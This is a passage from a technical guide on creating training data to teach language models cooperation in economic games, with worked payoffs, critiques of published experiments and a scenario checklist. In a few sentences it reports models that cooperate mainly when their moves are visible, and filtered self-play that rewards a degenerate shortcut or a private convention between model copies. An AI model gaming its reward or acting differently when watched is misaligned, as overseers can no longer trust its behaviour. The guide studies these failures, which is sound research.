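In a common-pool resource game, players take from a shared stock instead of adding to a pot. Suppose four people fish a lake that holds 100 fish, and the fish left at the end of each month double, up to 100. If each person takes 12 a month, 52 fish remain and the lake refills. If each takes 25, they get about twice as much that month and nothing afterwards. The game separates patient players from short-sighted ones, but a model can also empty the lake because it miscalculated the regrowth. A trainer should check the model's arithmetic before treating the move as greed.

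### Games with different roles

In the trust game, an investor can send money to a second player. The experimenter triples it, and the second player decides how much to return. Affonso cites averages for human players, who send about 50% of their money and return about 37% of the tripled amount. At those rates, an investor who starts with 10 sends 5, gets back about 5.6 and ends with about 10.6, so the investor gains little by trusting the second player.

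Tewolde and colleagues use a simpler version in which both players choose at once. If the investor invests, sharing gives both players 10, while keeping gives the investor 0 and the second player 20. An investor who doesn't invest may only be expecting the second player to keep. Similar pessimism can't explain why the second player keeps, because keeping earns more whatever the investor does. The total after an investment is 20 either way, so a player who cares only about collective welfare has no reason to share, but a player who dislikes inequality does. The second player's move is therefore useful for teaching fairness separately from concern for the total.

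The ultimatum game also separates the same two targets. If the responder rejects an offer, neither player gets anything. A responder offered 1 token out of 10 should accept whether they are selfish or want the highest total, but an inequality-averse responder may reject it. The dictator game removes the option to reject, so if a proposer offers less in it, their higher offer in the ultimatum game was probably due partly to fear of rejection.

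Bargaining over items adds private information about what each player values. Say two players must divide two books and two pens, and get nothing if they can't agree. The first values each book at 4 and each pen at 1, and the second has the opposite values. Giving each player one book and one pen is worth 5 to each, but giving the first both books and the second both pens is worth 8 to each. To find the better deal, each player has to learn what the other wants. A trainer who rewards a model only for its own share may also reward it for lying about its preferences.

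A trainer who trains a model on one of these games may learn little about how it will play another. In Affonso's negotiation games, models demanded between 32% and 51% of what was at stake, and the models that cooperated most in the prisoner's dilemma did not demand less.

### Settings that change the lesson

Rules about time and information can change the right move in a game even when the payoff table stays the same.

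*Number of rounds.* Tewolde and colleagues decide at random after each round whether to play another, so that players can't reason backwards from a known last round. With a 90% chance of continuing, games last ten rounds on average. Models don't necessarily respond to information about the number of rounds as theory predicts. In *Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models*, Chan, Riché and Clifton (2023) found that older models in the GPT-3 family behaved much the same whether a story described one meeting or endless meetings. In *FAIRGAME* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o received lower penalties when they knew the number of rounds, which suggests more cooperation, contrary to theory. A trainer who wants a model to take the number of rounds into account should include pairs of examples that differ only in the information they give about it and have different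 right answers.

*Visibility.* Hu and colleagues showed players either everyone's individual contribution or only the group average. In the baseline with averages, contributions fell by about 3 percentage points a round, and showing individual contributions offset the decline. Visible moves make reciprocity possible, but they could also teach a model to cooperate only when others can see its moves. GPT-4.1 contributed more than it predicted others would only when contributions were public and two of the ten players were programs that always contributed everything. Matched games with hidden moves would help distinguish reciprocity from cooperation that depends on being seen.

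The effect of letting players exchange messages depends on the game. In a stag hunt, a promise to hunt stag is easy to believe because a hunter who expects the other to join has no reason to break it. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, a player earns more by breaking a promise to cooperate. In chicken, a promise to yield gives the other player a reason to press ahead. When Cobben and colleagues added non-binding messages to their chicken stories, mutual crashes rose from 6% to 26%, and with contracts they rose to 38%. A trainer who allows messages therefore has to decide whether to reward keeping promises as well as making the right move.

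*Punishment.* In the four-player example above, a lone free-rider gains 6 tokens by withholding their contribution. If players can pay 1 token to take 3 from someone else, and all three contributors punish the free-rider, the free-rider falls from 22 tokens to 13, below the 16 they would have had by contributing. But each contributor also falls from 12 to 11, and would keep more by leaving the punishing to the others. A model can therefore learn to contribute without learning to enforce contributions. The severity of the punishment matters too. When Chan and colleagues asked an OpenAI model from the GPT-3 family how to punish someone who had broken an agreement, it initially recommended the option that was too lenient in seven of nine conversations.

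An unconditional cooperator and a tit-for-tat player make identical moves if their opponents always cooperate. This can easily happen when models generate the data. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, every pairing of two larger models cooperated for all 50 rounds when the prompt named the game and asked for a move without reasoning. Those records therefore contain no examples of how to respond to defection. When Llama-3-8B, the smallest model, replaced either player, both players defected in almost every round.

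Opponents that always cooperate can have a mixed effect. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, programs that always contributed raised the models' contributions over time, but the models also gave less relative to what they predicted the others would give. Affonso used 13 fixed strategies in the prisoner's dilemma, including tit-for-tat, random play and permanent retaliation. Training against a similar mixture would at least show a model that the same move can have different consequences.

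### One table in many stories

A model trained on numbers alone may not recognise the same dilemma in ordinary language, so trainers also put payoff tables into stories. The 3, 0, 4, 1 table is easy to turn into a story because each player starts with 1 point and can give it up to provide the other with 3.

For example, two translators each have one free hour. Either can spend it checking the other's draft, which saves the other translator three hours of corrections. If both check, each ends with three free hours. If only one does, that translator ends with none and the other with four. If neither does, each keeps one. The same payoffs could apply to two neighbours deciding whether to clear snow from each other's drives, or two companies deciding whether to report faults in each other's software.

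A story can change the game by adding a consequence that isn't in the payoff table. If the translators are friends, they may value each other's time. If they will work together next month, the game has another round. If an unchecked draft harms a client, a third person's welfare is at stake. The writer has to exclude these consequences or include them in the payoffs. Chan and colleagues struggled to invent convincing reasons why the proposer in an ultimatum game should lose money after a rejection, so in their version only the responder lost. This changed the game, because rejecting an offer no longer punished the proposer.

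*When Identity Overrides Incentives* (2026) describes one way to keep control, which is to choose the intended equilibrium first, then the payoffs, and only then generate a story. Filtering the results by hand left 53 scenarios. Cobben and colleagues instead started with descriptions of AI risks, asked GPT-5.1 which games could represent each one, and had it write the story and payoffs together. This makes the topics more realistic, but someone then has to check that the game fits the story.

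The trainer can also vary the size of the payoffs, since multiplying all of them by the same positive number leaves the best replies unchanged. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues used factors of 0.1, 1 and 10, and report that cooperation still changed with the stakes. If the trainer wants the model to ignore the scale, the training set could include all three versions with the same right answer.

Stories affect how models play even when the payoffs stay fixed. *Same Game, Different Story* estimates that cooperation is about 31 percentage points higher when the players are friends sharing something than when they are doing business. This is weak evidence because the estimate uses rates reconstructed from earlier publications, not new experiments. Cobben and colleagues tested the effect directly. On average, both players cooperated in 47% of their prisoner's dilemma stories. When models saw only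 the payoffs, they chose the equilibrium, mutual defection, about 91% of the time. Adding numerical payoffs to the stories also reduced the share of socially best outcomes in the prisoner's dilemma and chicken by 10.6 percentage points.

*Framing the Game* (2025) suggests that a visible payoff matrix signals to the model that its task is a game. A set of bare tables may therefore yield few cooperative examples, while a set of stories may yield many that depend on the setting, so using both is safer.

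### Whether the story still fits the table

Valid scenarios are hard to write. Chan and colleagues paid crowdworkers, people who do small tasks online, to write stories for several games. For the prisoner's dilemma, they replaced the numbers with three requirements: both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, each prefers to defect whatever the other does, and a player who defects gains at the other's expense. The first two requirements imply T > R > P > S, but the third is still useful for checking the prose.

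The researchers still rejected 34 of 80 crowdworker stories for the prisoner's dilemma, often because the story described chicken or a stag hunt instead. More than half of the stories they kept needed changes to at least 30% of the text. Three hired reviewers rejected 264 of the 400 prisoner's dilemmas written by a language model, text-davinci-002, most often because the reasons for defecting made no sense.

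The reviewers were unreliable too. The researchers answered the same questions themselves for 20 scenarios from each game and counted a false positive wherever their answers differed from the reviewers' majority. The false positive rate was 0.85 for the prisoner's dilemma, 0.3 for a game about punishment, and 0.28 for the ultimatum and dictator games. The reviewers had trouble judging whether the players' incentives were logically coherent, even after repeated feedback.

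In one story that the researchers accepted, the east and west coasts of the United States are at war. A coast that attacks a peaceful one conquers it, but if both attack, the states between them go to war with both. If being conquered is worse than that wider war, this can be a prisoner's dilemma. If the wider war is worse, it is chicken. The writer added that a coast under attack has a reason to defend itself, but the events alone don't show which outcome is worse.

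Newer models appear much better at writing these scenarios. Of the prisoner's dilemmas that GPT-5.1 wrote for Cobben and colleagues, 97.8% passed review, though only 65.4% of the stag hunts did. However, GPT-5.1 was also the reviewer, so it could have missed its own mistakes. A separate program found the correct payoff order in 1,530 of the 1,535 scenarios that passed, but it didn't check whether the stories matched the payoffs. Two people read 30 of the stories without the payoffs and chose the same game for 26. This is encouraging, but only five of the 30 were prisoner's dilemmas, too few to estimate how often GPT-5.1 accepts a faulty one.

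A game description can contain mistakes even without a story. In Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues' paper, players get 6 each if both choose Option A and 2 each if both choose Option B, while a player who chooses B against A gets 10. If these are points, A is the cooperative move, but the text calls it defection. The text would be right if the numbers were penalties. The version multiplied by 0.1 also has two payoffs reversed in one cell. These may only be errors in the write-up, but in training data they would teach a model the opposite of the intended move.

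### Hiding the name and swapping the labels

Many experimenters hide the game's name, as Tennant and colleagues did. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) also omitted any mention of prison or crime, but it called the moves C and D, which a model might recognise as the usual abbreviations for "cooperate" and "defect".

Naming the game in the prompt can greatly change how often a model cooperates. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Llama-3-8B cooperated 2% of the time when the prompt named the prisoner's dilemma. It averaged 51%, with large differences between runs, when the prompt presented the same payoffs as a neutral task. The three larger models' cooperation depended on the names of the moves, and it ranged from 0% to 39% in six randomly generated dilemmas with neutral names.

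*Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) argues that a model may recognise a game and still follow the prompt literally instead of playing from memory. It points out that models in prisoner's dilemma experiments don't play like typical people, or like players who know the trick and cooperate throughout. Hiding the game's name is still an easy precaution, and varying the payoffs also helps, because a model could recognise a familiar set of numbers.

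Neutral labels also introduce biases. Herr and colleagues gave four older models the same games, varying the order of the two moves, A and B, and which letter stood for cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-3.5 chose B every time when the prompt listed B first, and chose A about two thirds of the time when A came first. GPT-4o tended to choose whichever move came second.

Asking a model for its reasons doesn't necessarily expose the problem. In one of their stag hunts, a model chose B both when B meant hare and when B meant stag. It justified hare as the safer choice and stag as the one with the highest joint payoff. A trainer who read only one of these answers could easily keep it as a sensible example.

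Changing the order of the options is not enough to remove a model's bias towards one of them. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), a bias towards A remained when the researchers listed B first, so the model favoured the letter itself. A trainer therefore needs four versions of each game, with cooperation labelled A or B and either letter listed first. A model that always picks A, or always picks the first option, will then be right in exactly two of the four. Affonso randomised both the order and the letters, using six pairs such as J and F. By contrast, *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* kept A and B in the same order throughout its main experiment, and acknowledges that this may have affected the results.

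### A checklist for generated scenarios

1. Hide the payoff table and ask a reader to rank the four outcomes for each player from the story alone. Reject the scenario if the ranking differs from the table or if the reader has to guess.
2. Check the numbers with a program. A prisoner's dilemma needs T > R > P > S, a stag hunt needs R > T and P > S with R > P, and chicken needs T > R > S > P. If mutual cooperation should give the highest total, also require 2R > T + S.
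3. For a public goods game, confirm that the return per token is above 1/N and below 1.
4. Confirm that the story and the table both use gains, or both use losses.
5. Ask what each player would do if they knew the other's move. This catches most confusions between a prisoner's dilemma, chicken and a stag hunt.
6. Look for consequences missing from the table, such as friendship, legal penalties, future meetings or harm to someone outside the game.
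7. Check that the story states how long the interaction lasts and what the players can see, and that it doesn't assume either player's choice.
8. Give the story to a judge who doesn't know the intended game and who didn't write it. Mix in known examples of the wrong games and count how many the judge accepts.
9. After swapping labels or order, check that the payoffs and the right answer moved with them.
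10. Recalculate the points from the recorded moves. The software for *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) makes a similar check and blocks the release of results if the recorded payoffs don't match the assigned scale.

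## Computing the right move from a stated preference

Each training example needs a right answer, which a trainer can compute without anyone playing the game. The trainer writes a preference as a formula, has a program find the moves that score highest under it, adds the reasoning, and fine-tunes a model on the result. Lu and colleagues used this method to make two models from GPT-4o, one self-interested and one Kantian. Before any game training, GPT-4o cooperated almost regardless of the payoffs. The February 2026 version of their paper gives enough detail to recompute the right answers by hand, and some of them are surprising.

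### One formula with four terms

The game is the sequential prisoner's dilemma. Each player is equally likely to move first or second, and states a complete plan in advance. We can write each of the eight possible plans as three digits, with 1 for cooperating and 0 for defecting. The first digit is the move when going first, the second is the reply to cooperation, and the third is the reply to defection. A player with the plan 1-1-0 cooperates when going first and copies the other player's move when going second.

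The formula gives each plan a score:

score = (1 − κ) × own expected payoff + κ × own payoff if both players used this plan − α × expected points behind − β × expected points ahead

The first term depends on what the player believes the other will do. The second is calculated as if the other player follows the same plan, regardless of those beliefs. The weight κ (kappa), between 0 and 1, sets how much the player cares about one relative to the other. The other two terms are for inequality. In these, α (alpha) measures envy, the dislike of ending up behind, and β (beta) measures guilt, the dislike of ending up ahead.

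Suppose T, R, P and S are 90, 45, 15 and 10, and the first player has cooperated. If the second player defects, they get 90 points and the first player gets 10, a lead of 80. Lu and colleagues estimated a guilt weight of 0.61 for GPT-4o before training. At that weight, guilt over the lead subtracts 48.8 points from the 90, leaving 41.2, so cooperating is better because it gives 45. At the human estimate of 0.24, guilt subtracts only 19.2 points, so defecting is better.

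For the self-interested agent, which economists call *homo economicus*, all three weights are zero. The Kantian agent, *homo moralis*, also has no envy or guilt, but its κ is 0.5. It is not an altruist, since no term rewards it for the other player's points. But when both players use the same plan and are equally likely to have either role, each expects half of the pair's total. At full Kantian weight, the agent therefore looks for the shared plan that gives the pair the highest total.

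### When a Kantian should defect

If everyone cooperates in both roles, each player gets R. If everyone cooperates when going first but defects when going second, the first player gets S and the second gets T, so each player averages (T + S)/2 across the two roles. When κ = 1, the second plan is better by 50 to 45 if T = 90, R = 45, P = 15 and S = 10. If R rises to 55 and P to 20, full cooperation is better by 55 to 50.

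At κ = 0.5 the player's beliefs matter too. Lu and colleagues used the average guesses of the human subjects in the earlier experiment, which were that 33% of others cooperate when going first, 28% return cooperation and 11% cooperate after a defection. With the first set of payoffs, a player who uses 1-1-0 expects 0.28 × 45 + 0.72 × 10 = 19.8 points when going first and 0.33 × 45 + 0.67 × 15 = 24.9 when going second, an average of 22.35. If both players used the plan, each would get 45. The plan's score is the average of 22.35 and 45, which is 33.68.

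| Plan | Score with 90, 45, 15, 10 | Score with 90, 55, 20, 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1-1-0: cooperate first, then reciprocate | 33.68 | 41.04 |
| 1-0-0: cooperate first, always defect second | 39.89 | **41.43** |
| 0-0-1: defect first, cooperate only with defectors | **39.91** | 41.03 |
| 0-0-0: always defect | 23.25 | 27.70 |

The best plan for the first set of payoffs is 0-0-1, which reverses reciprocity by defecting on a cooperator and cooperating with a defector. It does well because the pair earns 100 points when exactly one player cooperates and only 90 when both do. The plan 1-0-0 also produces 100 points, but the first player is the one who cooperates, whereas under 0-0-1 it is the second. The two plans tie at full Kantian weight. At κ = 0.5, the assumed beliefs put 0-0-1 ahead by 0.025 points.

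With the second set of payoffs, the lower κ changes the answer from 1-1-0 to 1-0-0. If T is 90 and S is 10, a fully Kantian second player should return cooperation whenever R is above 50, but at κ = 0.5 and these beliefs, R has to reach about 55.7. A trainer therefore has to choose κ and the beliefs to fully specify a "Kantian" target, and small changes in either can change the label.

### From a solved game to a training example

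Lu and colleagues made 400 examples for each agent, all from the sequential prisoner's dilemma. Each example had its own payoffs, which were whole numbers from 0 to 100 with T > R > P > S. It contained a system message describing how the agent decides, a user message describing the game, and an answer with the calculation and the best plan. The Kantian agent's system message included the weighted formula in words. A program filled in a template, so no person or larger model had to write the reasoning.

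One of the self-interested examples has payoffs of 90, 81, 38 and 34. The answer starts with the second player, who earns more by defecting whether the first player cooperated (90 rather than 81) or defected (38 rather than 34). It then gives the first player's expected payoffs, which are 0.28 × 81 + 0.72 × 34 = 47.16 for cooperating and 43.72 for defecting. The right plan is therefore 1-0-0, which means cooperating when moving first and defecting when moving second.

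Of the 400 examples, 320 were filtered to keep only payoffs for which the target agent's best plan differed from those of other types, such as an altruist or an inequality-averse player. This is a good way to handle payoff tables that fit several preferences, but it seems to have skewed the self-interested set. A self-interested player always defects when going second, so its best plan is always 1-0-0 or 0-0-0. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that they included many payoffs where cooperating first was best in order to separate this agent from the others. A model could get most of those examples right by answering 1-0-0 every time.

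The written reasoning needs checking separately from the label. In the Kantian template as printed, the rule for replying to a defection gives weight to the Kantian term when the agent cooperates first. It should do so when the agent defects first, because if everyone used a plan that cooperates first, nobody would ever face a defection. If the training files contain the same error, some explanations support a different move from the one in the final answer.

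### How the trained models played

The researchers gave both trained models the same test as the original GPT-4o. They also tried describing each preference to the original model in its instructions, without any training. These are the average rates of cooperation in the six sequential prisoner's dilemmas:

| Model | Going first | After cooperation | After defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-4o | 97% | 98% | 2% |
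| Told to be self-interested | 66% | 100% | 34% |
| Trained to be self-interested | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Told to be Kantian | 99% | 99% | 0% |
| Trained to be Kantian | 98% | 89% | 6% |

Prompting clearly failed for the self-interested agent. GPT-4o almost never defected on a cooperator, even when told to earn as many points as possible for itself, while the trained model always did. But the prompt was weak because it contained no formula. Lu and colleagues accept that more detailed instructions might have worked, though they would count these as supplying a decision rule rather than a preference. A closer comparison would give the original model the formula and let it work through the calculation.

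Kantian training changed little in five of the six games, which the averages don't show. In those five, the trained model always played 1-1-0, nearly what GPT-4o did before training. In the game with payoffs of 90, 45, 15 and 10, the trained model cooperated 90% of the time when going first, and it cooperated slightly more often after defection (38%) than after cooperation (32%). The paper's discussion gives these rates for the game with 90, 55, 20 and 10, but its results table lists them under 90, 45, 15 and 10.

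Lu and colleagues take the drop in cooperation as a sign that the model responds to the moral logic of the payoffs. The calculation above partly supports them, since the three highest-scoring plans for that game all defect on a cooperator. The formula also produces the reversal. A second version of the Kantian model, without what the researchers call identity cues, played the best plan, 0-0-1, in every session. But the main version did not learn that plan. It cooperated first 90% of the time, so at most a tenth of its answers could have been 0-0-1.

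This means that correct labels may not teach the reciprocity a trainer wants. Requiring 2R to be greater than T + S would have excluded this game, but that isn't enough at κ = 0.5. The payoffs T = 90, R = 51, P = 35 and S = 10 meet the requirement, and 0-0-1 is still the best plan. It would be safer to list the solver's answers and look for plans that nobody would want to teach.

In the game with 90, 55, 20 and 10, the trained Kantian model always played 1-1-0, although 1-0-0 scores 0.39 points higher. By the formula's measure, this is a small mistake. But the label contains only the highest-scoring plan, so supervised fine-tuning treats a plan that is 0.39 points worse as just as wrong as one that is 14 points worse.

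The self-interested model has a more serious problem. It played 1-0-0 in all six games, but cooperating first is best in only one of them under the beliefs in its training examples, and in none under the beliefs it stated during the test. The researchers suggest that their choice of payoffs caused this.

The labels may have made the problem worse. The cooperative first move was called LEFT and coded as 1 in training, and it had the same name and code in the trust and ultimatum games used for testing. The self-interested model chose it every time in all three games, so it may have just learned to begin its answer with a 1. Swapping the labels would help show whether this happened, but the published tests don't include a swap. The format also limited answers to 20 characters, so neither model could write out the calculation that had filled most of each training example.

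### Other games and other players

The training examples contained no trust or ultimatum games, so these games were a first test of transfer. Both trained models did badly as responders in the ultimatum game. In the most unequal version, accepting the offer earned the responder 15 points and rejecting it earned 10. The original GPT-4o accepted 54% of the time, the Kantian model 2%, and the self-interested model never. Neither formula gives a reason to reject, since neither includes envy. Across all six versions, acceptance fell from 92% before training to 56% for the self-interested model and 49% for the Kantian one.

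In the trust game, the self-interested model returned money 55% of the time, down from 95%, although keeping it always earned more. The version without identity cues returned it 9% of the time. Lu and colleagues conclude that these cues have a limited effect. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the gap between 55% and 9%, or with the Kantian model, which accepted 49% of ultimatum offers with the cues and 86% without them. The trust game's printed instructions also contradict themselves about whether LEFT or RIGHT ends the game, so its results need some caution.

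The Kantian model's predictions changed too. In its training examples, the stated share of other players who return cooperation was 28%. After training, it predicted 80%, close to its own rate of 89%. It may have confused "suppose the other player did the same" with "the other player will do the same". That confusion would harm an agent dealing with strangers, since most of the human subjects did not return cooperation.

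### Estimating the new preferences

The same formula can summarise how a model plays. Lu and colleagues searched for the weights that made each model's actual choices most probable, allowing for some randomness.

| | Envy (α) | Guilt (β) | Kantian weight (κ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human subjects | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| Original GPT-4o | 0.04 | 0.61 | 0.05 |
| Self-interested target | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Self-interested model | −0.03 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
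| Kantian target | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Kantian model | −0.01 | 0.44 | 0.41 |

The rise in κ from 0.05 to 0.41 is the best evidence that the Kantian training worked as intended. However, the Kantian model's guilt weight is still far from zero, and the self-interested model's κ moved away from its target. The researchers treat the weights as a description of behaviour, not as preferences they have found inside the model. They also point out that κ is hard to estimate when a player expects others to act as it does, because the first two terms of the formula are then almost equal. The trained Kantian model does expect this, so the problem applies to its κ.

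In their summary of the project, Chen and colleagues, three of the same four researchers, give different weights for the original GPT-4o. Their guilt weight is similar, at 0.67, but their envy weight is 0.18, over four times as high. Since estimates for the same unchanged model can differ this much between accounts, small differences between trained models don't mean much.

### Cars and prices

The first test outside the games used dilemmas about self-driving cars. A car can stay on course and kill ten pedestrians, or swerve and kill its one passenger. The original GPT-4o and both trained models called swerving the moral choice in all 200 sessions, compared with 74 to 79% of people, so this question couldn't distinguish the three models from each other.

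A second dilemma had 20 pedestrians and put the model in the car with either a family member or a coworker. The researchers asked the model how likely it would be, from 0 to 100, to buy a car that saves the most lives. The self-interested model averaged 20 with the family member and 87.5 with the coworker. The averages were 66 and 67 for the Kantian model, and 66 and 71 for the original GPT-4o. Lu and colleagues interpret the self-interested model's scores as self-interest and the Kantian model's as a consistent rule.

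The first interpretation is doubtful, because the self-interested model gave a 0 to the car that protects its passengers when a family member was on board. A self-interested buyer should want that car. The Kantian model's ratings were steady but close to those of the original GPT-4o. In the February figures, the original is closer to people than the Kantian model on most questions, although Chen and colleagues write that the Kantian model tracks human judgements more closely than the other two models.

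The other test was a market with two sellers, where each unit cost $1 to make. Two copies of a model set prices for 300 rounds, in three separate runs. One prompt warned against actions that undermine profit. The other encouraged risky exploration and mentioned that undercutting a rival usually sells more. Without collusion, economic theory predicts a price of $1.47, while a single owner of both firms would charge $1.93. These are average prices over the last 20 rounds:

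| Sellers | Prompt to protect profit | Prompt to explore |
|---|---|---|
| Two copies of the original GPT-4o | $1.84 | $1.53 |
| Two self-interested models | $1.73 | $1.48 |
| Two Kantian models | $1.64 | $1.44 |

The Kantian pair charged the least under both prompts, which is good for customers. Its prices also changed least between prompts, by 20 cents, compared with 31 cents for the original. When a Kantian model faced a self-interested one under the first prompt, it charged a little more, $1.68, and seldom changed its price after settling on one. Lu and colleagues suggest that this steadiness helped its rival keep prices high.

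The researchers describe the low prices as consistent with Kantian preferences, but their formula predicts higher ones. If both sellers charge the same price, each earns the most at $1.93, so any weight on "what if we both did this?" pushes the price up. With the simulation's demand formula and κ = 0.5, two Kantian sellers in a single round would each charge about $1.71, well above the $1.47 that two self-interested sellers would charge. A Kantian who counted customers among "everyone" might charge less, but the training formula counts only the players, so the preference it defines probably did not cause the low prices.

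Three runs per pair is also very few, and the two accounts of the experiment disagree. Chen and colleagues say the self-interested sellers settled at the monopoly price, but the February paper reports that they settled about 20 cents below it.

### Safety benchmarks

The most striking result outside the games is on StrongREJECT, which tests models against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards). On a sample of 100 harmful requests, GPT-4o's safety score rose from 0.22 to 0.84 after training. OpenAI's o1, which had special safety training, scored 0.88. The trained model was also slightly less likely to refuse harmless requests that contain alarming words. Its score on XSTest, which measures this, rose from 0.92 to 0.96, though Lu and colleagues mistakenly report a gain of 0.08.

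On BBQ, a test of social bias, accuracy on questions whose text gives the answer rose from 0.72 to 0.97. Factual accuracy hardly changed. This model appears in the February paper only as "the fine-tuned model", but Chen and colleagues identify it as the Kantian one.

It would be remarkable if 400 worked games had taught a model to resist jailbreaks, and it is unclear whether the Kantian preference was the reason. There are no scores for the self-interested model, which had the same kind of training with a different formula. If it improved as much, the cause might be the step-by-step calculations or something about fine-tuning through OpenAI's service, rather than the preference. Running the same tests on that model would be an easy way to find out how much the preference matters. GPT-4o was also the main judge of the answers. Lu and colleagues reported the safety gains in the abstract of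 their January 2026 version but left them out of the February abstract.

### What a formula can and cannot settle

The main advantage of this method is that outsiders can check it. Anyone with the payoffs, beliefs and weights can work out whether a label rewards defectors or a low price contradicts the stated preference. This would be much harder with labels from human raters or another model's judgement. Chen and colleagues propose that independent evaluators test models on unseen payoffs and stories, because a real preference should predict those choices too. They would also require a new test whenever the model, its instructions or its tools change.

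But a clear formula shows only what the models were trained to do. The trained models departed from their formulas in the ultimatum game, even though it was also a small game with numerical payoffs. The self-driving car dilemmas have no payoff table, so the right answer can't be computed from the formula.

The solved answers are also narrow because every example assumes the same beliefs about the other player. If every example says "28% of others return cooperation", the data never shows how the right move changes when the other player nearly always does. Trainers could fix this fairly easily by varying the percentages and solving each game again. For example, with κ = 0.5 and payoffs of 90, 55, 20 and 10, whether a Kantian should return cooperation depends on how often others are assumed to cooperate when moving first.

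Repeated games are harder. The plans here have three decisions and no history, so they can't be used to teach a model to forgive a mistake or to cooperate in the last round. In a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, a plan that depends on all the other player's earlier moves has 1,023 decision points. A program can still find the best plan, but only if the trainer specifies how the other player would respond to each possible history. Most of the work is then in modelling the other player, and it may be simpler to let models play the game.

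## Recording model play and selecting what to keep

When a repeated game is too complicated to solve in advance, a trainer can let models play it, record what they write, and fine-tune on the games that went well. Researchers call this filtered behaviour cloning or rejection fine-tuning. It is supervised fine-tuning in which the trainer uses a rule to choose which records the model imitates.

The basic algorithm has five steps:

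1. Have the model play a few hundred games, usually against a copy of itself, and save each player's side of each game as a separate record.
2. Give every record a score.
3. Keep the records that score above a threshold, such as the average for the batch.
4. Fine-tune the model on those records.
5. Repeat with the new model until the scores stop rising.

Selecting good games from recorded play, like reinforcement learning, only requires a way to recognise good play. But the trainer throws bad games away, while most reinforcement learning algorithms also use them to make the bad moves less likely. Collecting rare behaviour takes many games. If one game in a hundred passes, a trainer has to run 50,000 games to get 500 good ones.

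### An early test in Deal or No Deal

Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, tried the algorithm on Deal or No Deal, a game in which two players bargain over five to seven books, hats and balls. The players exchange messages, then each submits a private list of the items they want. Both players score if the lists add up exactly to the items available, and otherwise both get nothing. A player's own items can be worth at most 10 points.

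The researchers changed the aim of the game with a single number, λ (lambda). Each player's reward is X + λY, where X is the value of their own items to them and Y is the value of the other player's items to that other player. At λ = 0, players care only about their own points. At λ = 1, both receive the combined total, so their interests are identical. At λ = −1, one player's gain is the other's loss.

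Suppose the first player can get a deal worth 8 points to them and 2 to the other player, or one worth 6 and 5. At λ = 0 the first deal is better for them, by 8 to 6. At λ = 1 the second is better, by 11 to 10. The preference switches when λ passes two thirds.

Liao and colleagues used GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, and ran up to ten rounds of 500 games each, keeping the records with above-average rewards. They then had crowdworkers play against the models, and collected 1,175 of these dialogues. The table gives average rewards before training and the best averages after it:

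| | Against a copy, before | Against a copy, after | With people, before | With people, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own points only (λ = 0) | 0.4 | 5.8 | 0.8 | 4.9 |
| Combined points (λ = 1) | 0.7 | 12.1 | 4.6 | 11.6 |

The model's scores against a copy of itself were 14 and 17 times higher after training. Untrained GPT-4 averaged 4.3 and 8.8 against itself. The gains with people are probably more important, because two copies of a model can learn a private convention that nobody else understands. In the cooperative version, though, scores with people began to fall before the tenth round.

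### What the model learned

The multiples are so large mainly because GPT-3.5 started near zero. It reached a valid deal with itself in only 6.8% of games. It often failed because it invented items or submitted a list that contradicted what it had just agreed to. After training, the two versions reached deals in 96.4% and 91.0% of games, and the share of messages that were false or inconsistent fell from about a quarter to 6% and 4%.

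Liao and colleagues attribute almost all of the improvement to these extra deals and very little to better negotiating. A rough check is to divide the average score by the share of games that ended in a deal. With own points only, a deal was worth about 6 points to each player both before and after training. With combined points, this rose from about 10 to about 13, so the cooperative deals probably got better. But when the trained cooperative model played with people, only 38% of games ended in a deal where neither side could have gained without the other losing.

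The threshold helps explain this. In the first round the average reward was below 1, so any deal worth at least a point passed. That left about 34 games out of 500, which could teach the model how to finish a game but not much about which deals to prefer. The filter became more selective as the average rose. At an average of 5.8, if the reward counts only a player's own points, the same rule would favour the player who gets more out of a deal. For example, when a deal splits 8 to 4, the filter keeps the record of the player who got 8 and discards the other player's.

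Even the cooperative version isn't a social dilemma, because at λ = 1 a player gains nothing by taking more than the efficient share. The model's success is evidence that filtering can teach coordination, but only weak evidence about whether the model would cooperate when it could gain more by not cooperating.

In the strictly competitive version, few games ended with a positive score, so the researchers also kept games that ended in a deal with a score of zero. The model then learned to submit the items that the *other* player should receive. When two copies of the model both made this mistake, their lists were still compatible, so the filter counted the games as successes. In preliminary tests with people, about 95% of games ended without a deal.

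*Never Stop Thinking* (2026) describes a similar failure outside negotiation, in a model that searches for information and was trained over several rounds of filtering. One round lacked a check that later rounds had. The model copied the shortcut of searching only once from the records, and got worse at questions that need several steps.

### Copying a larger model

If a model rarely plays well, a trainer can start by training it on records of a better model's games. Liao and colleagues could not improve two open models, Mixtral 8x7B and Llama 2 70B, by self-play because they too rarely scored above zero. When they trained GPT-3.5 on GPT-4's successful games before self-play, its cooperative score with people rose from 4.7 to 11.0. Self-play then raised it only to 11.7, and by the third round it had dropped to 10.5.

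An early test of this kind of copying, called distillation, in social dilemmas used much weaker models. Lore, Ilami and Heydari (2024), in *Large Model Strategic Thinking, Small Model Efficiency*, asked Llama 2 70B for a move and a reason in 20 scenarios, which paired four games with five settings such as a summit or a meeting of friends. They trained the 7B version on the answers without selecting the better ones. On the scenarios used in training, the small model closed an average of 18% of the gap in cooperation with the large one, though in a few the gap widened. The abstract gives a figure of 46% across all games, which is hard to reconcile with the even lower figures for new settings. In a public goods game that wasn't in the training data, the small model's average donation rose from 5.49 to 5.92, while the large one always gave 7.

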